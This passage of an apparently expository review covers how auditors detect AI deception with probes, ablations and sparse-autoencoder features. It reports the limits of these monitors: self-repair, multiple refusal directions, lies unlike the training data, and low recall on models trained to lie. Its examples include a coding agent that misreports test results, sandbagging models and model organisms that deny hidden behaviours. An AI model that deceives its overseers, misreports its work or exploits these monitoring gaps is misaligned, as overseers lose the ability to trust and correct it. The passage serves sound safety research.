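Self-repair may also depend on training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of one name mover grew steadily as researchers fine-tuned the model on the Mary and John task. If the same happens with unwanted behaviours, models trained heavily to misbehave could have more backup than models that picked up the behaviour incidentally.

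### What an auditor can infer from an ablation

If the agent keeps misreporting its tests after the auditor ablates the deception direction, the direction may never have contributed to the false reports, which would mean the agent was using another route all along. Alternatively, the direction may have contributed until the auditor removed it, and later components then made up for its absence.

An auditor cannot safely stop monitoring a component just because ablating it changed little. Using an idealised model of redundant computation, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes that a negative ablation result is not by itself evidence that a component is unimportant.

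Rushing and Nanda are less worried about research that only needs to sort components into important and unimportant, because importance is so unevenly distributed that the main components should still stand out after partial repair. This partly reassures a researcher looking for a behaviour's main mechanism. It helps less with clearance, because a component that is fully repaired on the audit's prompts would not stand out.

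Measuring direct effects as well would reveal a component like A in the table. But many components work by influencing later ones and contribute little to the output directly, as McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla's early layers. If the deception direction works this way, its direct effect will be near zero even if the false report depends on it.

Ablating components together is more informative, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the auditor also cannot predict the result of a joint ablation by adding up individual scores. In one of the paper's tests on the Mary and John task, ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

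Gong and colleagues propose a faster method in which the auditor removes the components already known to matter, then ablates each remaining one and checks how much larger its effect is than in the intact model. This takes about two runs per candidate instead of one for every combination. They also prove that some comparison of this kind is necessary, because a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every individual measurement of the intact model.

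On GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Across a wider set of mechanisms, its scores correlated only weakly with how much repair each head provided (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also starts by removing the main route, so the auditor must already know what that route is. It can't be used if the probe has detected nothing and nobody knows how the agent produces its false reports.

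A probe only reads activations, so it doesn't trigger self-repair. But a probe trained on one route may miss cases where the agent uses a second route during normal operation, as GPT-2 Small seems to do with its backup name movers. Patrawala and colleagues' result gives another reason the model may not use what a probe finds. Part of what the probe reads at one layer may be gone after the next.

The self-repair measurements above all come from factual recall, choosing a name, judging a statement true or false, or predicting the next word of ordinary text. They show that models can have backup routes, but not that deception uses them. The studies also measure the effect on a single word, whereas a false test report involves many tokens and usually some earlier decisions.

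Two ablation studies examine behaviours closer to those auditors look for. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers prompted models to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. As the researchers ablated more of a selected set of heads, the models' activations gradually moved closer to those under honest prompting, and their accuracy recovered further. One would expect this if many heads contribute to sandbagging, whether or not the remaining heads compensate for the ablated ones.

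In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating 50 neurons in a small Qwen model mostly removed the phrase "I'm unable to assist" from its responses to harmful requests, but the model usually still refused in other words, for example by stating that the request was illegal and unethical. The refusal may have survived through self-repair, or the neurons may have controlled only the wording. An auditor who searched the answers for the usual phrase would have wrongly concluded that these neurons were essential to refusal, which is the opposite of the mistake in the table.

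## Is refusal or deception represented in a single direction?

An auditor who monitors one direction assumes that the behaviour always shifts the activations along it. Early work on refusal supported this assumption. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies found several directions for refusal, and the evidence for a single deception direction is even weaker.

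### Cones of refusal directions

Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. This is about 0.02 for a small model with 2,304 numbers per activation, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance even though the angle is 60 degrees.

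Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They required that adding more of a direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it affects refusals but leaves answers to harmless requests alone. Take $N$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other. They span the cone

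$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}\}.$$

Combinations of two perpendicular directions $b_i$ with non-negative coefficients fill a quarter of a plane, and combinations of three fill a region shaped like the corner of a room. The region is a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting one of the $b_i$ would work against refusal.

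Wollschläger and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models, four Qwen 2.5 models and one Llama 3 model, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had little effect on refusal. The effect weakened markedly in Gemma 2 2B at five dimensions. It weakened less in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models' activations have more dimensions.

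A probe pointing along one edge of a five-dimensional cone would register nothing if the activations shifted along another edge. A probe pointing through the middle would register a shift along any one edge at less than half its strength, because its cosine with each edge is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. However, the cones only show which directions change refusal when researchers intervene, and ordinary refusals may not use the edges separately. If every refusal shifts the activations along all five edges at once, a probe on any one of them could be enough.

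### Representational independence

Two directions at right angles may still affect each other. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, and a later layer adds half a unit along $b$ for every unit it receives along $a$. An activation that enters that layer with 4 units of $a$ and 1 of $b$ leaves with 3 units of $b$. If a researcher removes $a$ beforehand, the activation leaves with 1 unit of $b$. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

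They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in an ordinary run, and $x^{(l)}_{-b}$ the activation at the same layer when $b$ is removed throughout the model. Directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, a) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-b}, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, b) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-a}, b).$$

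The stricter definition requires that removing one direction not change how strongly the activations express the other. Directions at right angles are guaranteed to meet this requirement only at the point of removal. The definition also covers the changes that removal causes in later layers, including those that produce self-repair.

Several refusal directions nearly met this standard, although those the search added later tended to have weaker effects. The search penalised differences between the cosines over the first 90% of layers, so the independence is approximate. The directions' effects also added up in Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that they work through partly different mechanisms. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of the directions towards the same target answers and can't rule out other regions that their search missed.

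### Erasing a deception direction and training again

For deception, researchers have mostly asked how many directions carry a readable signal. Iterative null-space projection is one way to find out. A researcher trains a linear probe, erases its direction from all the activations, and trains a new probe on what remains. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, erasing it replaces each activation $h$ with

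$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w.$$

The researcher repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing. If only one direction carries any signal, the second probe should already fail.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models instructed to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions. Their probes found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

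These counts can overstate how many separate representations a model has. For example, deception might shift activations by one unit on each of two axes, while activations otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 3 on the second. The best linear probe would rely mostly on the first axis, where activations vary less, and have an AUROC of 0.77. Erasing the probe's direction would leave most of the shift on the second axis, where a new probe would still reach 0.58. The method would therefore count two directions for a single shift.

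*Beyond Liars' Bench* used the same method in July 2026 to test whether a deception signal survives erasure on lies unlike those in the training data. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. They tested the probes on four other sets of lies, reading activations 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe before erasure and of the null-space method after it.

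| Lies in the test set | Early layer, before | Early layer, after | Deeper layer, before | Deeper layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

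The first row is the clearest case, since nearly all of the signal survived at both depths. The early-layer result for hazardous questions supports the same conclusion. Elsewhere the original AUROC was close to or below 0.5, so there was little or no useful signal to erase. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many directions were erased. Given Boxo and colleagues' result, we would expect most of the signal to survive a few rounds of erasure.

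For denials about the user's gender, the deeper probe's recall at the default threshold fell from 10% to 1%, while its AUROC barely changed.

The AUROC of 0.14 in the last row means that the probe usually scored honest answers above lies. The researchers also trained a fresh probe on half of that test set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question that asked whether the last response was deceptive. On the other half, its AUROC was 0.94. The activations therefore contained information that separated these lies from honest answers, but the direction learned from other lies didn't capture it. The 0.94 is an optimistic estimate because the fresh probe may also have learned peculiarities of that test set.

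The results also depended on which type of lie was used to train the probe. Probes trained on omissions were best at detecting denials of hazardous knowledge at both layers, but probes trained on fabrications were best at detecting the model's false claims about itself at the deeper layer. Training on all three types together never produced the best probe.

### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

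A direction that reveals a behaviour may not change it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports one case where the same direction does both and another where it doesn't, both in Gemma 2 2B. In the first case, the model normally wraps structured data in formatting marks. A single direction showed whether it would do so, and adding that direction stopped it every time.

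When asked about invented places and facts, such as the capital of "Norlandia", the model made up answers, even though a linear probe separated invented from real items perfectly from the fifth layer on. Steering along the difference between the average activations on invented and real items made it invent even more. A different direction did make the model decline to answer. Its cosine was only −0.06 with the difference in averages and 0.12 with another direction that detected invented items well.

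Those two good detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so a low cosine doesn't prove that two directions do different jobs. Many nearly unrelated directions can separate the same cases, and Galeone and colleagues therefore conclude that the angle alone can't predict whether a direction will steer a behaviour. An auditor who finds a small cosine between refusal or deception directions also has to test what each direction detects or changes.

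*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judges the instruction harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) studied GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. It found that the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations but had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. An auditor who monitors only the refusal direction could therefore miss requests that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway.

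In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) studied deception in Llama 3.1 70B by comparing lies that a prompt demands (instructed) with lies that a scenario only gives the model a reason to tell (spontaneous). Over the response tokens, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 by chance. The two directions therefore share a component but are far from identical.

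Training on spontaneous deception produced the better detector, but instructed deception generally produced better directions for steering. Luikham measured detection by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of deceptive and honest answers that a probe classifies correctly. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.98 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.89 on spontaneous deception. In steering tests with an incentive to fabricate, an AI judge gave the unsteered answers an average fabrication score of 6 out of 100. Adding the instructed direction raised the score to 85, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. However, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on omissions in the same kind of scenario.

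The best token for steering was also a poor one for detecting spontaneous deception. At the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, probes for spontaneous deception scored only 0.53, barely better than guessing. Yet the directions that Luikham derived from that token were the best for steering. A monitor built from a successful steering experiment and applied at the same token would miss much of the spontaneous deception or raise many false alarms. These results come from one model, and the same AI judge labelled the spontaneous lies and scored the steered answers. Random directions also appeared to turn 35% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 97% for the instructed direction.

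The coding agent could have the same gap between detection and control. The probe might detect false test reports well even if ablating the probe's direction doesn't change them. Conversely, if steering along some direction stops the false reports, the auditor still has to measure how many of them a probe on that direction would flag.

### When a named feature stays silent

Sparse autoencoders give auditors features with names such as "deception", but a feature can be inactive on clear examples of the concept it is named after. This is partly due to feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature, which may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no general one. An auditor who finds all the narrower features can combine them.

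Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains and usually works. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also carried the first-letter information. When the researchers removed the first-letter component from that feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

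Absorption follows from how researchers train these networks. A common training method penalises the sum of the feature strengths to keep few features active. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Rebuilding $p + c$ with separate features takes two features of strength 1, for a total of 2. A single combined feature pointing along $p + c$ rebuilds it equally well with a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Because the penalty is smaller, training favours switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever the combined "short" feature is active.

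Absorption happens when every case of a narrow concept is also a case of a broader one. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number that an ordinary linear probe classifies correctly. The rate probably understates the problem, because it includes a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes their place. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a measure of partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

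False test reports are a narrow kind of deception, so a dictionary might contain both a general deception feature and a specific one for misreported tests. If the specific feature absorbed the general one, the general feature would be zero on the false test reports the auditor wants to catch. The first-letter studies don't show that this happens with deception, but features labeled as deception do sometimes fail to activate.

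In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), models played a game in which lying about their secret role helped them win. All 38 models lied at least once. In the Gemma model whose features the researchers examined, only one of the expected features, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active during lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples. Absorption could explain this, but so could inaccurate labels, since a language model wrote them. The work is preliminary and doesn't report how often each feature failed to activate during lies.

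Unlabelled features seemed to work better in a second test, in which the researchers asked a Llama model to act on inside information. The model's overall pattern of features separated answers that carried out the trade from refusals. However, the most useful features concerned topics such as financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may have tracked whether a trade took place rather than whether the model was deceiving anyone.

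An auditor can reduce the risk by training a probe on all the features together, so that the probe can use the specific features that absorbed a general one. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, these probes did about as well overall as probes trained on the same model's raw activations.

### When one direction is enough

A single direction may still be good enough for some behaviours. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this for refusal. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete requests and of tasks the model can't perform. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The refusals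 differed mainly in wording. For example, directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral objections or warnings about illegality.

The similarity is less striking at high steering strengths, where Gemma 2 9B refused over 90% of all requests whichever direction the researchers used. But Joad and colleagues also found a similar trade-off at lower strengths. This may be because the kinds of refusal share a small core of sparse autoencoder features, to which each kind adds some of its own. The core doesn't account for all refusals, since the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities after the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds had a much broader effect. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues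 make no claim about much larger ones.

To show that one direction is enough to control a behaviour, a researcher would have to use it to increase and decrease the behaviour across many kinds of cases, much more reliably than random directions do. For monitoring, the direction has to flag cases of the behaviour. An auditor of the coding agent could collect confirmed false reports of several kinds, such as a failed test reported as passed, a skipped test reported as run and a deleted test left unmentioned. They would train the probe on all kinds but one, measure its recall on the one left out at the audit's threshold, and repeat this for each kind. Recall would have to be high for every kind, because the probe could miss one kind almost entirely and still have a high average. Each kind also needs enough independent cases for the rule of three to give a useful bound.

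The auditor can then erase the direction and train a second probe to see whether it catches false reports that the first one missed. Suppose each probe catches 80 of 100 false reports. If both catch the same 80, the auditor loses nothing by ignoring the second direction. If the second probe catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed, an auditor who monitors only the first direction misses 20 reports instead of 4. The two probes could have the same AUROC in both cases, so the auditor has to compare which reports each one flags, with the thresholds set so that together they raise no more false alarms than the audit allows.

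## How often do deception probes miss deception?

In published tests, deception probes have missed from about 4% of lies to all of them. The 4% figure comes from the best-known test, and a later correction raised it to 27%. Probes have done much worse on models trained to lie and on lies unlike those in their training data.

### The best-known result and its correction

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training. Researchers insert a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's answer under two sets of instructions. One set tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive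 one. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe reads the activations before the statement turns out to be true or false. The answer is the same in both cases, so the probe can separate them only by what the instructions changed inside the model.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on scenarios with much more elaborate deception, in which the model conceals insider trading, deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, or plays a character with a reason to lie. They reported AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as the insider trading one, and a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. They measured that false-alarm rate on answers to everyday requests unrelated to deception. Honest answers within the scenarios may be harder to tell from lies.

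In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that they could reproduce this recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores each token, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold should be the score that 1% of everyday *responses* exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all those responses and used the score that 1% of *tokens* exceed. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using whole-response scores, recall on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

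Uneven response lengths could produce a gap like this. Suppose 98 of 100 everyday responses are 200 tokens long, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other two are five tokens long, and every token scores 3 in one and 4 in the other. The short responses supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the value that 1% of tokens exceed is just under 1. Both short responses have average scores above that threshold, so 2% of responses are flagged instead of 1%. To flag only one of them, the auditor has to raise the threshold to 3, which means missing a lie with an average score of 2.

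Cooney and colleagues don't say what caused the gap in the real data. But the probe stayed the same, so recall can only have fallen because the corrected threshold was higher, and the original 96% must have come with more than 1% false alarms. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could change recall a lot.

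### Models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues then compared four lie detectors, two of which read activations. One is the probe just described, which they call the Apollo probe because its developers worked at Apollo Research. The other is a new follow-up probe. After the model has answered, the auditor asks "did you lie in the last message?", and the probe reads the activation at the token where the model replies yes or no. They trained it on conversations about which country a famous city is in. The model told the truth in some of them, and in the rest it lied and then either confessed or denied lying.

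The other two detectors use only what the model outputs. One looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 questions unrelated to its answer. The other is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the instructions to lie. The judge rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection. For the three detectors other than the judge, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of everyday responses and trained each detector separately for every model.

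One test of deception probes used trivia questions that a model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, so the correct answers to the questions it lied about were known. The test combined these questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 and the follow-up probe 0.82.

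A balanced accuracy of 0.84 doesn't mean that the probe catches 84% of lies. Because balanced accuracy averages recall ($r$) with the share of honest answers left unflagged ($1 - f$),

$$r = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1 + f.$$

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means a recall of 69%, close to the corrected 73% for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenarios. So when someone tells a model to lie, a good probe seems to miss about three lies in ten.

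All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, because most earlier evidence came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. But the trend is loose. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable model by the index Cooney and colleagues used, the Apollo probe scored 0.84 and the follow-up probe only 0.73. The two probes' scores can also differ widely on the same model, as on Gemma 4 31B, where the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and the follow-up probe 0.68. The judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

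### Models trained to lie

If someone tells a model to lie, a probe may partly detect the effects of that instruction. Auditors worry more about models that learned to lie in training. To test this case, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, with seven hidden behaviours between them, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One invents academic citations when asked about AI safety, another assumes that every user is a woman, and a third gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. Each reasons openly about its behaviour but denies it in the answer when the auditor asks.

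The auditor asked the organism about its actual behaviour, where a denial was a lie, and about behaviours it didn't have, such as knowing the user's age or hair colour, where a denial was honest.

The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the original Qwen models followed prompts to lie, but 0.52 on the organisms. The follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The accuracy of the detector that uses unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

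If the false-alarm rate were 1%, these figures would imply recall of about 5% for the Apollo probe and 31% for the follow-up probe. But the threshold guarantees that rate only on everyday responses. If the Apollo probe wrongly flagged 10% of the honest denials, for example, its recall would be 14%. Its AUROC on the organisms was 0.75, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, so some of the lost accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold. To place it better, an auditor would need answers from the suspect model that they know are honest.

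Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the training or the type of lie caused the probes' poor results. They instructed an original Qwen model to assume the user's gender and deny doing so. The Apollo probe failed again, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it seems unable to detect this type of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so its poor results on the gender organisms probably come from the fine-tuning.

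The judge did best on the organisms, at 0.82, but the selection of cases favoured it. To make sure that a denial was a lie, Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A judge that reads the reasoning has an advantage on such cases that it would lose on a model that doesn't write down what it knows. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

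Better training data can raise these figures. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained on about 153,000 transcripts of false and honest statements. In October 2026, the researchers tested them on seven of the institute's organisms and one of their own, which secretly steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. The median AUROC was 0.91, well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues report for both of their probes, although the test conversations differ. Median recall was 40%, but it ranged from 5% for the organism that fails at maths to 94% for the Bird Labs organism. In total, the probes caught 958 of 2,442 lies.

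Recall didn't follow AUROC closely. For an organism that promotes itself over other assistants, the AUROC was 0.90 but recall was only 17%. For one that assumes the user is a woman, the AUROC was lower, at 0.81, but recall was 48%. More elaborate probes hardly helped, since four designs, from a set of linear probes to a small transformer, had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91. A baseline that used no activations did about as well, with a median recall of 39%. It only compared how likely the organism was to admit or deny the lie when asked.

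A probe that misses most of a model's lies can still help an auditor catch the model. The probe flagged 45 of the self-promoting organism's 261 lies. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it would flag about five of 261 honest denials, so an auditor who asked that many times would notice the excess. It flagged 13 of 282 lies from the organism that fails at maths, compared with about six expected from an honest model. That is much weaker evidence, particularly because many of the answers respond to the same few questions. An auditor would also need to know which hidden goal to ask about, and would need honest denials from the same model to set the threshold as the researchers did.

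### Lies unlike the training data

The Apollo probe's failure on denials about gender suggests that a probe may need training on the type of lie it is meant to detect. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in February 2026. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions given to the model (such as to bluff or to conceal something), the factual statements (such as ones about whales or history), the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while none of the other three factors explained more than 3%.

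The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, partial truth and lying under pressure, along with others that varied only the wording. With the original "pretend you are a deceptive person" instructions, the mean AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small sample of labelled answers, reached 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

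The gain varied widely between tests. On a game in which the prompt can instruct the model to lie, the original probe scored 0.984 and the best match 0.985. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697. For deliberate underperformance on evaluations, it rose from 0.518 to 0.657. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC above 0.96 for deliberate underperformance using nearly the same method, but on a larger model and with different answers.

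The 0.797 figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each match after seeing how the probes did on the labelled data. They also tested choosing probes in advance, using artificial datasets that each contained one known type. The probe written for that type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best in only eight. When they split each real dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

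An auditor usually can't match the probe to the lie, because they don't know what kind of lie the model might tell. The coding agent might falsely claim that a test passed, leave a failure out of its report, or deny having edited the test. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes. But each extra probe adds false alarms, so the auditor would have to make every threshold stricter.

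Training a single probe on more varied instructions didn't solve the problem either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and tested it on the models that Cooney's team had told to lie. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

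The activations usually contain the information these probes miss. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Testing a probe on lies like those it was trained on is therefore a very poor guide to how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers that these models produced. They trained small probes on lies that the models told on instruction. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on further lies of that type, but an average of 0.67 on three types they had not seen. The probes for Llama and Mistral were close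 to guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47, when a model under pressure picked a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question.

As the training set grew beyond about 560 conversations, the probes kept improving on the type of lie they were trained on, but their average AUROC on new types declined slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data make a probe rely more on features specific to one type of lie, including traces of the instruction to lie.

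If that explanation is right, more varied training data should help, but *Telling FIBS* supports this only weakly. When its probes were trained on a fixed number of examples, 15,000 or more, it made almost no difference whether the examples came from a few of the 28 sources or all of them. Adding more examples did help. The probes got steadily better at spotting agents that secretly pursued a harmful side task as the training data grew to about 153,000 examples, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.987. The two studies used different probes, tests and amounts of data, so it isn't clear why more examples helped in one and hurt in the other.

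### When lies score lower than the truth

Some probes do worse than guessing on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, because they rank honest answers above deceptive ones. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026) examines such a case in Llama 3.3 70B, where the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, read at layer 20 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.109 on these denials, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

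A probe trained by the same recipe at layer 40 corrected this reversal, with an AUROC of 0.936 on the denials. But it scored 0.338 on concealed insider trading, where the layer-20 probe published with Liars' Bench had scored 0.93. An auditor who had tested only one of these behaviours would have chosen a layer where the probe usually ranks honest and deceptive responses in the wrong order for the other.

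Reversing the sign of the scores turns an AUROC of 0.109 into 0.891, but an auditor needs labelled lies of the kind in question to know that the ranking is inverted. Without them, the auditor would take the low scores on lies as evidence of honesty.

Natarajan and colleagues offer one explanation for their low score of 0.374 on MASK, which is that the probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found the same kind of reversal for hazardous knowledge in a Mistral model and attributes it partly to the gap between artificial training conversations and more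 complex test prompts.

The layer 40 probe has an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of everyday responses. The AUROC is high largely because the lies and the honest answers are worded differently. Of the lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers aren't. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

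To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." These 78 lies and 112 honest replies differ in whether the model knew the answer, but they also respond to different questions. The layer-40 probe's AUROC dropped to 0.779. Random directions often score well above or below 0.5 on such a small set, and the top of their usual range was 0.733.

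Al Zami and colleagues also tried two directions that need no labelled lies. They built a persona direction by having the model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor or an expert who pretends to be a novice, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtracted the average activation for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. They built a knowledge direction by asking 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserting the same denials after every question. Because the denials are the same, the difference in average activation between the two sets should reflect whether the model knows the answer.

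Each direction had a different weakness. The broadest persona direction ranked lies well in Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.899 over five types of lie. But it scored 0.721 on the identical denials, within the range of random directions, so on lies about knowledge it mainly tracked the wording. The knowledge direction scored 0.793 on those denials in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral. It barely beat the random directions in Qwen and didn't beat them in Gemma, though the Gemma test contained only 34 lies. The knowledge direction did less well on other types of lie, where the persona direction was usually stronger, and in Gemma its ranking reversed on lies the model was instructed to tell.

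Neither approach gave high recall. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies, the highest figure for any of the six detectors tested on any of the four models. The probe trained on instructions caught 32% and the knowledge direction 21%. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of honest answers, these figures rise to 77%, 66% and 56%.

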